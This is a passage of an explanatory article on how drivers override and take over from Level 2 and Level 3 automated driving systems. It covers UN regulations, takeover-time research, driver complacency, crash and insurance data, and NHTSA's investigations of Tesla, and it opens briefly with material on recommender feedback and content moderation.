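"Not Interested" is one piece of evidence among many, and later viewing can outweigh it. A driver who overrides the car by braking does not have to keep braking for the override to last. A recommender could make a user's choice last in a similar way by excluding a topic until the user allows it again. TikTok's keyword filters come closer to this, although they miss unwanted videos that don't contain the filtered words.

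### Removal, exposure and harm

A report can succeed by getting the item removed, reducing how many people see it, or reducing the harm it does. Removal is the easiest of these to measure and often the only one platforms publish data on, but it does not guarantee the other two.

In Li and colleagues' experiment on X, every copyright notice led to removal, but the removals barely changed how many people saw the pictures. Removed posts had an average of 7.4 views, and posts left up had 9.1. The researchers waited 17 to 19 days before filing the notices, and most of the views had probably already happened by then. Late reports can therefore do little to reduce exposure, even when all of them lead to removal. YouTube's controls, by contrast, reduce one person's exposure without removing anything.

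The number of views is an imperfect guide to harm. Thousands of strangers may scroll past an intimate picture without recognising the woman in it, but she could lose her job if her employer sees it once. Jiménez-Durán found that people who had been attacked became more active, but this is not clear evidence of less harm either. They may have felt safer, or they may have spent the extra time arguing with their attackers.

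Evidence about harm outside the platforms is rare. The best available concerns Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and fined them for failing to remove hateful ones. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz found that after the law took effect, posts became less hateful and people used the moderated platforms more. Hate crimes against refugees fell by 1% for each standard deviation (a typical difference from the average) of exposure to the law's effects.

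This reduction is small, but it is in violence rather than clicks. The estimate comes from comparing more and less exposed cases, so it could be wrong if hate crime was already changing at different rates among them for other reasons. The law combined complaints with deadlines and fines, so we cannot tell from the study how much complaints alone would have reduced hate crime.

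## Designing the handover from car to driver

Engineers have to decide in advance which of a driver's movements count as an override and what each one switches off. At Level 3, they also have to design handovers in which the car signals that the driver, who may be watching a film, must take over. These handovers have to allow for the time drivers need, the mistakes they make in a hurry, and the possibility that they never respond.

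Two UN regulations set the main rules in Europe and many other countries. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h, and *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024) covers Level 2 systems. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the agreement behind these regulations.

### Brake, wheel or button

Drivers can usually take over with the pedals, the steering wheel, a button or a stalk, but they can also touch any of these by accident, for instance by nudging the wheel with a knee. If the car treats every slight push as an override, it may stop steering when nobody is ready to drive. Requiring a hard push means that a driver who is trying to avoid something has to push against the motor that is turning the wheel.

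At Level 2, Regulation 171 limits the steering force needed for an override to 50 newtons, roughly what it takes to hold up a 5-kilogram weight. The car may let the driver make small corrections, such as steering around a pothole, without ending the assistance. At Level 3, Regulation 157 leaves the force and its duration to the manufacturer, who must specify both and vary them according to signs of attention such as the direction of the driver's gaze. A car could therefore accept a light push on the wheel from a driver watching the road but ignore the same push from one who is asleep.

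Designers also have to decide whether braking ends all of the assistance or only the speed control. On a Tesla, it ends automated driving altogether. Regulation 171 also allows a partial override, in which the car may keep helping with the steering after the driver brakes but may not resume speed control until she takes a separate action. If she presses the accelerator instead, the car resumes speed control afterwards.

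If braking switches off the whole system, a driver who brakes with her hands off the wheel leaves nobody steering. If it switches off only the speed control, she may not realise that the car is still steering. Under Regulation 157, the system switches off if she is holding the wheel and brakes harder than the car was braking. If she brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows down as she wants, but the system keeps steering and issues a takeover request.

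The regulation also requires the off button to be protected against accidental use, for example by needing a long or double press, and the car must make sure that the driver is holding the steering wheel. The car may weaken or block a driver's input that is about to cause a collision.

*Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025) compared the pedals, a button and the steering wheel as ways to take over from the car in a driving simulator. Thirty drivers aged 23 to 38 each made three motorway trips at 110 km/h, one with each control. They got 5 seconds' warning before they had to join or leave the motorway. On the last trip, they also came around a curve and found two crashed vehicles in their lane.

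The pedals generally gave the fastest and safest takeovers, especially in the emergency. The button was the slowest control there, and drivers who used it came closest to a collision, perhaps because they still had to brake or steer after pressing it. Steering was the slowest control for joining and leaving the motorway, and it produced the sharpest movements. Only ten drivers used each control in the emergency, so the ranking is tentative.

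Steering is a better way than braking to start some manoeuvres. In an earlier experiment that Karimi and colleagues review, drivers who took over by braking needed longer to change lanes than those who took over by steering, and their times varied more. In another study, where drivers had all the controls available at once, they mostly braked in heavy fog but preferred to steer in light fog when no collision was imminent. A car that accepts several controls lets the driver use whichever one suits the situation.

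### Showing who is in control

A driver who wrongly thinks the car is driving itself may do nothing when she needs to act. Under Regulation 157, the car must show a symbol, such as a steering wheel with the letter A, and a second sign close to the driver's view of the road. The second sign stays constant while the system is driving and flashes or changes colour when the driver has to take over. A takeover request must also include a sound or a vibration.

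Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* (2019) shows why a visual warning alone is not enough. In a simulator, 40 drivers received a sound and a visual warning on the central console when the automation failed. Half said they had not seen the visual warning. More than three-quarters accelerated and steered instead of braking. A third of those drivers later thought they had braked, so drivers' memories are a poor record of what they did in a takeover.

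When the driver turns off one system, both UN regulations also forbid the car to switch automatically to another that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Otherwise, she might think she had full control while a less capable system was doing part of the driving.

### From the request to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h towards roadworks that it cannot handle, and its driver is watching a film on the car's screen. The takeover then goes through several overlapping stages:

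1. The car issues a takeover request and stops the film.
2. The driver looks up at the road.
3. She puts her hands on the wheel.
4. She works out where the other vehicles are and what the problem is.
5. She brakes or steers.
6. She brings the car to a steady speed and position in its lane.

Researchers do not agree on when to stop timing a takeover. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) point out that some studies measure the time until the driver's hands are back on the wheel, and others the time until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. The review uses the second, later endpoint. Steering or braking usually counts as deliberate once the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

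The choice matters because drivers can be physically ready before they understand the situation. Two studies in the review found that the time people took to get ready hardly varied between scenarios, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. The time they take to act deliberately depends more on the scene. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds in either case.

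Regulation 157 allows a car that has issued a takeover request to hand over control once the driver is holding the wheel and appears attentive, for example by looking ahead. She may do both before she understands why she has to take over. Cameras can't show whether she understands, and the introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges that driver monitoring cannot yet directly detect whether a driver's mind is wandering.

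### How long drivers take

The best-known average takeover time comes from a 2019 meta-analysis, led by Bo Zhang, of 129 studies. According to Liang and colleagues, it covered 520 takeover cases and found an average of 2.72 seconds. The means in individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table converts some of these times into distances, assuming the car does not slow down.

| Time after the request | Distance at 120 km/h | Distance at 60 km/h |
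|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds, the average takeover time | 90 m | 45 m |
| 7 seconds, a common warning time in experiments | 233 m | 117 m |
| 10 seconds, the usual minimum wait before a Level 3 car starts to stop by itself | 333 m | 167 m |
| 19.8 seconds, the longest mean takeover time | 660 m | 330 m |

The car travels the 90 metres before the driver takes her first deliberate action. If she then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs another 69 metres to stop.

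An average also hides the slowest drivers. In experiments published in 2017, Eriksson and Stanton found that most people respond fairly quickly but some need much longer. They concluded that 7 seconds may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers, even though it is well over twice the average in the meta-analysis. Urgency may explain part of this difference, because people tend to respond faster when a collision is close. An average that includes many emergencies is therefore a poor guide to how long drivers would take if they could choose.

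The type of warning affects how long drivers take to respond. In one study, drivers watching a video took an average of 2.42 seconds with a visual warning alone and 1.88 seconds with a visual warning and a vibration. The effect of age is less clear. One experiment found that older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61 seconds, while another found no significant difference. In the Mineta Transportation Institute study, drivers aged 55 and over drifted the least from the centre of the lane.

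### When a fast takeover is a bad one

Drivers tend to take over sooner when they have less warning, but they often do it less well. In one study in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers with 3 seconds' warning took over after 2.07 seconds on average, while those with 11 seconds' warning took over after 3.47 seconds. The second group may have used the extra time to look around. A manufacturer that judged its design by takeover time alone would prefer the 3-second warning.

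A common measure of takeover quality is the minimum time to collision, which is how close in time the driver came to hitting something. If a car is 40 metres from an obstacle and approaching it at 20 metres per second, its time to collision is 2 seconds. A takeover with a minimum of 4 seconds seems safer than one with a minimum of 1 second. But a driver can keep the minimum high by braking violently, which is unpleasant for passengers and may surprise the driver behind.

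Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, including lane position, heart rate and comfort, but no agreed way of combining them. Two experiments on the same design can therefore lead to opposite conclusions if one is based on collisions and the other on drivers' reports of how they felt.

Collision rates in simulators show that warnings matter. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* describes an experiment with 72 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. Drivers who got a timely warning had a 6% probability of a collision, compared with up to 52% for those who got none. Heavy traffic often outweighed the benefit of the warning. These figures come from a 2025 review draft and do not show how takeover quality differs between, say, a 5-second and a 10-second warning.

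### How much warning to give

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the automation can no longer cope. Liang and colleagues divide it into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to finish the manoeuvre after her first action. In the studies that reported both a takeover time and a recommended time budget, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds. Drivers could need more time than this, because researchers can recommend only budgets they have tried. Of the nine studies in the review's table that tried more than one budget, six recommended the longest.

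Another experiment tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate. Adding a 4-second buffer to the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds gives a time budget of 6.7 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 223 metres. But in a study that gave drivers 10 seconds' warning, the slowest driver took 6.7 seconds to take over. With the same buffer, she would need 10.7 seconds, or 357 metres.

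Giving everyone a very long warning also causes a problem. If the car requests a takeover long before there is anything to see, the driver may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore expect results to improve as warnings get longer, then gradually get worse. They have not measured which length works best, and it probably differs between people. In one study, elderly drivers preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one.

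Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long the individual driver will need to take over and adjust the warning to match. It could base the prediction on the traffic, the position of the driver's hands and where she is looking. The most dangerous error would be underestimating the time a slow driver needs, so the buffer also has to cover errors in the prediction.

The car can give a long warning only if it detects the problem early. If its sensors recognise an obstacle 200 metres ahead, a driver travelling at 120 km/h has 6 seconds to respond, even if she needs longer. At 60 km/h, she would have 12 seconds. Drivers in the Mineta Transportation Institute study also kept better control at 55 mph than at 65 mph, which is another reason for the car to slow down while it waits for the driver to take over.

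### What simulators leave out

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where researchers can test dangerously short warnings without hurting anyone. But participants know they can't be injured, and they expect something to happen during the session. The drivers in Karimi and colleagues' study practised with each control shortly before using it. Their simulator vibrated but did not move, so they could not feel the car brake or turn. An owner who has watched films for months while the car drove the same motorway, without a takeover request, may respond quite differently.

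Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers on real roads that four manufacturers reported, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. The drivers were probably test drivers paid to watch for trouble, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly someone could put down a book and take over. The time to first action is also weak evidence of whether the manoeuvre that followed was a good one.

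### When nobody responds

The driver may be asleep or ill, so a Level 3 car needs a way to stop without her. Under Regulation 157, the car keeps driving after the takeover request. Within 4 seconds of the request, it must strengthen the warning and, if the car is moving, add a vibration. If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts a fallback stop, though normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over while the car slows down.

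At a constant 120 km/h, the car travels 333 metres during the 10 seconds. It then needs another 139 metres and about 8 seconds to stop, for a total of 472 metres and 18 seconds. For an event it knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop first, which here means at least 472 metres before the exit.

The car cannot give the driver advance warning of a load that has just fallen off a truck. The regulation requires it to request a takeover as soon as it detects such an event, but the load may be much closer than 333 metres. The car must therefore brake or steer away without relying on the driver, and it is allowed to use its full braking power if a collision is imminent. After a severe failure, it is allowed to start the fallback stop at once, although it may no longer be able to meet all the requirements.

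Where the car stops also matters, since a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the fallback, for example to reach the hard shoulder. If the car cannot do so safely, it may have to stop in its own lane. The driver must restart the car before turning the system on again.

At Level 2, the warnings have a different purpose, which is to bring the supervising driver's attention back before anything goes wrong.

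| | Level 2: Regulation 171, 2024 text | Level 3: Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a warning | Hands off the wheel for more than 5 seconds or eyes off the road for 5 seconds, at speeds above 10 km/h | The system reaches a limit or fails, or the driver seems unavailable |
| Stronger warning | Within 10 seconds for hands, 3 seconds for eyes | Within 4 seconds |
| If nobody responds | The car starts to stop within 10 seconds of the first stronger warning | The car starts to stop after 10 seconds at the earliest, except after a severe failure |

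The car may delay its warning to hold the wheel by up to 5 seconds if the driver is looking at the road. If she looks away and every later step takes as long as the rules allow, 18 seconds pass before the car starts to stop. At 120 km/h, it travels 600 metres in that time. These time limits do not establish whether such warnings keep supervising drivers attentive enough to prevent crashes.

A Level 3 driver may look away, but she has to remain available. The car must have detected at least two signs that she is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns her, and if she doesn't react within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

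The Level 2 rules are becoming more permissive. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed changes that allow hands-off driving on motorways and let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). ETSC, a road safety campaign group, considers the technology risky. A proposal in April would let cars omit requests to hold the wheel at up to 130 km/h on roads similar to motorways, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. Without those requests, the car would depend more on its cameras to tell whether the driver is paying attention.

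In June 2026, the UN adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving. They do not cover assisted driving, and officials expect them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

### Reducing needless overrides

Drivers also take over when the car has not signalled and would have handled the situation without them. A driver who overrides needlessly loses the benefit of the automation and may take the wheel before she understands the traffic. She may still have a sensible reason, such as being unable to tell whether the car has detected a cyclist ahead. Participants in the UC Davis experiment were generally comfortable letting the car drive in easy conditions but preferred to intervene in complex or uncertain ones.

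Giving drivers the information they lack is a better way to reduce unnecessary overrides than making overriding harder, which would also hinder drivers who need to act. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), a study in the journal *Human Factors*, tested this approach in complex urban traffic. Drivers ended automated driving on their own initiative less often when they received information about what the car perceived, and the information did not slow their response when they had to take over.

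The second result answers the objection that a display could distract drivers or make them complacent. The first is harder to interpret, because fewer overrides are an improvement only if the missing ones were unnecessary. Suppose drivers override 100 times and prevent a collision in 10 of those cases, so precision is 10%. A display then reduces the total to 60. If all 10 necessary overrides remain, precision rises to 17%. If only eight remain, precision still rises, to 13%, but two collisions happen that drivers would have prevented without it. A manufacturer therefore has to check separately whether drivers still step in when the software is wrong.

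The display also affects whether a driver takes over. If it marks every vehicle and person the car has detected, a driver who sees a cyclist on the road but not on the screen has a reason to take over. But if the cyclist is on the screen and the car is not going to give way, seeing the cyclist there reassures her when she needs to act. Showing the car's intended path or next manoeuvre as well would let her check what it is about to do.

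## Whether supervising drivers make automated driving safer

A Level 2 car often cannot alert its driver to take over, because its software has not detected its own mistake. The driver has to notice the mistake herself, perhaps after months with nothing serious to correct.

A supervising driver and the software together are almost certainly safer than the software alone, since Level 2 systems are not designed to drive unsupervised. But most people would otherwise drive themselves in a car with automatic emergency braking, so supervised automation makes driving safer only if it leads to fewer crashes than that.

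### Two chances to catch a hazard

The main argument for supervision is that people and software fail in different ways. The software may keep a safe distance while the driver glances at her phone, and she may see a vehicle that the software misses. If the software misses one hazard in 1,000, an attentive driver misses one in 100 and their failures are unrelated, both miss the same hazard only once in 100,000. Digital Trends (2026) reports that a driver said Full Self-Driving did not slow down for a railway crossing in fog while a train was moving through it. He swerved at the last moment. Crash records don't include crashes that drivers prevent, so they understate what supervising drivers achieve.

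In practice, the driver's failures and the software's are related. Low sun can dazzle a driver and a camera at once, and the driver may watch less carefully as the software improves. For example, a system might make a dangerous error every 100 miles while its wary driver misses one error in 1,000, so that one goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. A later version might make an error only every 10,000 miles, but if its driver has relaxed and misses one in five, one goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles. Uncorrected errors would then be twice as frequent, even though the software makes errors one-hundredth as often.

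These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument against supervision works only if the driver's attention falls by a larger factor than the software's errors do. Once errors are rare enough, inattention can no longer cancel out the improvement. If the software made an error only every 200,000 miles, the car would be safer than the first version even if the driver missed every error. The danger is greatest when the software is reliable enough that people stop watching but still makes errors they have to catch.

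### Why attention fades

Automation complacency is people's tendency to check a system less carefully when it usually works. Watching the road takes effort, and a driver who keeps checking a reliable system almost never finds anything wrong. Looking at a message rewards her at once and almost never has a bad consequence, so she learns that she can look away.

A supervising driver's experience is misleading because it is too short. If the system makes a dangerous error every 100 miles on average, she will have seen about 20 errors after 2,000 miles. If it makes one every 10,000 miles, there is an 82% chance that she will have seen none. She will then have had no practice at recognising an error and will expect the car to handle the situation when one occurs, so she may wait before braking.

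The research broadly supports this account. Cretch, Spray and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence review exploring human factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, reviewed 59 studies of Level 2 systems, selected from 6,210 papers, for the UK Department for Transport. Drivers using these systems were less attentive and less aware of their surroundings than when driving manually, and misplaced trust made them slower to respond. Many also overestimated what the systems could do. The studies ranged from simulator experiments to surveys, so the drop in attention is better established than its size.

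*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a field study that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Twenty-nine volunteers each drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than off. Volvo updated the software during the research, so the researchers analysed three groups separately. The first two became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout, although it had the newest attention reminders.

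The third group also contained only frequent highway drivers, and the researchers could not say whether the updates explained any of the differences. The drivers also chose when to switch the system on. Some may have done so on quiet stretches, or because they wanted to eat, and they might have been distracted then anyway. This is less of a problem for the change over time, which also appeared in earlier research described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020).

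### How a car checks that someone is watching

Many cars monitor the driver's attention with a torque sensor, which detects the slight turning force of hands on the steering wheel. The sensor may warn an attentive driver who has a light grip and miss a daydreaming driver who has a firm one. A cabin camera comes closer to measuring attention because it follows the driver's face and eyes. It has been the main monitor in Teslas since 2024, according to Digital Trends. Poor lighting can keep the camera from seeing the driver clearly.

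If the monitor detects no sign of attention, the car strengthens its warnings, sometimes by pulsing the brakes, and then slows to a stop, much as the UN rules for Level 2 require. Some systems then cannot be switched on again for the rest of the trip. This lockout ends the immediate risk, and the prospect of losing a convenience gives drivers a reason to respond earlier. In an IIHS survey, about 40% of people who used Tesla's Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise said they had been locked out at some point, according to CBT News.

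Manufacturers differ widely in how quickly their systems escalate alerts. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that one Nissan system gave both a visual and an audible alert about six seconds after the driver stopped paying attention, and pulsed the brakes at around 21 seconds. Seven other systems did not combine two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 460 metres. Of the 14 systems tested, 11 were rated poor and none good, according to Cars.com's *Study: Most Automaker Partial Automation Driving Systems Need Improvements*. The ratings are based on how the safeguards work and do not measure how often the cars crash.

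A second IIHS field study shows why a good response to warnings may not mean much. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car, which at the time relied on a torque sensor to detect hands-off driving, gave them 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half were false alarms, because the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

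Drivers usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same person. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% while the number of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to deal with the reminders, but during them and the 10 seconds on either side, they looked away from the road more often than before and more often had both hands off the wheel. A manufacturer that tracked only escalations would wrongly conclude that its drivers had become more attentive. The sample is small, and drivers may form different habits in newer cars with cameras.

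Letting drivers share the steering may keep them more attentive than asking them to prove they are paying attention. Some cars let drivers make small steering corrections without switching off the automation. Owners of these cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations most drivers would find unnerving, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. These are survey answers, and people who like to steer may choose such cars.

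### What insurance and crash records show

Distracted drivers could still crash less if the software made up for their inattention. IIHS (2024) and its data arm, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), looked for this benefit by comparing Nissans and BMWs that had Level 2 systems with similar ones that had only simpler safety features.

In HLDI's analysis of insurance claims, Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles than those without. Adding Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. Among BMWs, the reduction was 13% with the warning and emergency braking alone and 25% with adaptive cruise control as well, but the Level 2 system again brought no statistically significant further reduction. Claims do not record the type of road, so a benefit on motorways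 could be hidden by minor collisions in car parks.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police reports from 17 states, which let her separate crashes by type of road. Her study, *Convenience or safety system?*, at first seemed to show a large benefit for the Nissans.

| Crash rate of Rogues with ProPILOT Assist | On motorways and similar roads | On roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
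| Rear-end crashes, compared with Rogues with emergency braking alone | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departure crashes, compared with Rogues with lane departure prevention alone | 25% lower | 31% lower |

The right-hand column gives reason to doubt that the system caused the reductions in the left-hand column. Drivers have little reason to use ProPILOT Assist on slow roads, and below 37 mph it keeps the car centred in its lane only when there is another vehicle to follow. If the system caused the reductions, they should be largest on motorways. Something else about these cars or their owners probably caused at least part of the difference. Better headlights may be one cause, because Rogues with the system were more likely to have them and the lane departure gap on motorways grew to 43% in the dark.

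For the BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on lane departure crashes on either type of road. She concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. This does not show that it has no effect, because the owners' other advantages could have mattered more on slow roads than on motorways, leaving room for a real benefit on motorways. The cars were also five to 11 years old when the study appeared. But two studies with different data found no clear benefit from Level 2 automation, and both found one from emergency braking, which works without driver supervision.

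### Comparing miles with the system on and off

A more obvious method is to compare crashes per mile with the system on and with it off. The result can be badly wrong even if every crash and mile is counted correctly.

A system that has no effect on safety can seem to prevent crashes if owners use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. In a hypothetical example, cars crash 0.4 times per million miles on motorways and twice per million miles in cities, with or without the system. Motorways account for 90% of the miles owners drive with the system on, but only 30% of the miles they drive with it off. Owners therefore crash 0.56 times per million miles with the system on and 1.52 times with it off, so it seems to prevent 63% of crashes. Even if the system caused 25% more crashes on both types of road, it would still seem to prevent more than half.

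Weather distorts the comparison in the same way if drivers turn the system off in snow. A good override also distorts it, because the difficult miles that follow count as manual driving. Comparing the cars with the national average introduces further differences between vehicles and between drivers. New cars have safety features that many old ones lack. In Cicchino's data on the Rogue, emergency braking with collision warning was by itself associated with 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The owners of expensive new cars may also be older or more careful than the average driver.

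Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot, usually as miles driven per deployment of an airbag or similar device. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which such a device deployed, and may miss even a severe crash if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna. Only 18% of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag deployment. At that rate, a car that had a police-reported crash every 500,000 miles would deploy an airbag about every 2.8 million miles. Comparing its airbag figure with other cars' police-reported crashes would therefore make it look more than five times as safe as it is. Using airbag deployments for both groups corrects this error but doesn't account for differences in the roads they drive on.

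In 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles, Autopilot switched off on average less than a second before the first impact, according to an earlier NHTSA document. A count limited to crashes with the system on at impact would leave out many of these, even though the automation had been driving until it was too late for anyone to act.

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. Tesla could give a free month of Full Self-Driving to a random half of the owners who do not have it, then compare all crashes in the two groups, whether the system was on or off. Both groups would have about the same mix of roads, weather and drivers.

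### Autopilot crashes from 2018 to 2023

NHTSA's investigations are better evidence about how supervision fails than about how often. The agency began in August 2021 with 11 incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. The cars were using Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane while adaptive cruise control manages the speed. By the end, investigators had reviewed 956 crashes, and NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside about half because the data were poor, another driver was at fault or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. The other 467 fell into three groups:

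- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard
- 145 in which the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road
- 111 in which the driver seems to have switched off the automated steering by accident.

The first group includes 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. For 109 of these frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least 10 seconds in 19. The average takeover in the previous section took 2.7 seconds, so most of these drivers had time to act. In a larger set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

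These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks at the time, which suggests that the checks did not measure the attention that supervision requires. The figures do not show how often supervision fails, because they exclude drivers who braked in time. Separating the effect of Autopilot from ordinary inattention would also require a similar analysis of crashes in manual driving.

Other crashes followed accidental overrides. Turning the wheel switched off Autopilot's steering but left its speed control on, so a driver who did not notice was in a car that held its speed but no longer steered itself. In a detailed analysis of 55 such crashes, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. NHTSA also criticised Autopilot for resisting drivers' attempts to steer and then switching off its own steering. The competing systems it tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically.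 NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak attention checks with a system that encouraged drivers to trust it heavily.

### The recall of December 2023

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to recall 2,031,220 cars. It conceded in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that in some circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". A software update made the visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer easier to switch on and off, and added checks for use outside motorways. It also suspended drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

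By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is much less clear whether the update made drivers more attentive. Within about four months of the recall, NHTSA had learned of 20 crashes in updated cars and opened a new inquiry. Twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that the update failed, because it could have prevented others. The agency's own tests gave it better reason for doubt, as did Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Investigators also told Tesla that they could find no difference between the attention warnings before and after the update, according to the Associated Press (2024).

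### Full Self-Driving and sudden errors

In most of the frontal crashes with Autopilot, the hazard was visible for several seconds. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into errors that may leave even an attentive driver very little time to react. The inquiry covers about 2.88 million cars and began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The two most common complaints were that cars drove through red lights and entered lanes of oncoming traffic.

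Some cars had apparently stopped at red lights and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. A driver waiting there has little reason to expect the car to move. Drivers can have even less time to react when the car is in the wrong lane. Two cars 50 metres apart, each travelling towards the other at 50 km/h, meet in 1.8 seconds, and even a driver who is watching the road needs some of that time to notice the mistake. Better driver monitoring would not help much here, so NHTSA is asking whether the software warns drivers of what it is about to do and leaves them time to stop it. Some sudden errors are less dangerous, and NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard when it closed an inquiry into unexpected braking.

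By December 2025 the agency was investigating 62 complaints, up from 44 when it opened the inquiry. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports Tesla's general defence that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. This is a good defence when the driver was asleep, but it is weak when the driver was watching and had no time to intervene.

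The inquiry into Full Self-Driving in poor visibility is based on nine crashes, one of them fatal, and became an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that when the car gave any warning that its cameras were impaired, the warning came immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that an updated warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla had said publicly in April 2025 that new technology eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras, but NHTSA's concerns extend to the updated system.

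NHTSA is examining six more incidents and suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led the company to report too few crashes. The agency needs an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

On the night of 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, at motorway speed and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring both officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. When Digital Trends reported on the crash, nobody had independently confirmed that the software was driving, though the car's data logs may show whether it was. If the driver's account is right, the software failed to respond to a lane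 closure marked with cones and flares, and the driver monitoring failed to stop a sleeping man from using it. If the software was off, the crash shows only the danger of falling asleep at the wheel.

A month later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described further deaths in crashes where one of the two systems was reportedly on. The federal records are partly redacted, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the software or the driver made the decisive mistake.

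### Who takes the blame

After the Fairfield crash, the California Highway Patrol said that technology does not relieve drivers of their responsibility to drive safely. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, however, argued in a 2019 paper that a person with limited control over an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

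Her argument fits the red-light cases well, because the driver is held responsible for a decision the software made, which the driver may have had a second or two to reverse. It is less convincing when someone chooses to sleep or read messages after a warning from the car to watch the road. Removing that person's responsibility could also make other drivers even less careful. But the drivers in NHTSA's crash review were already fully responsible and still did not watch closely enough. The agency called their misuse foreseeable, which means manufacturers should expect it and design for it.

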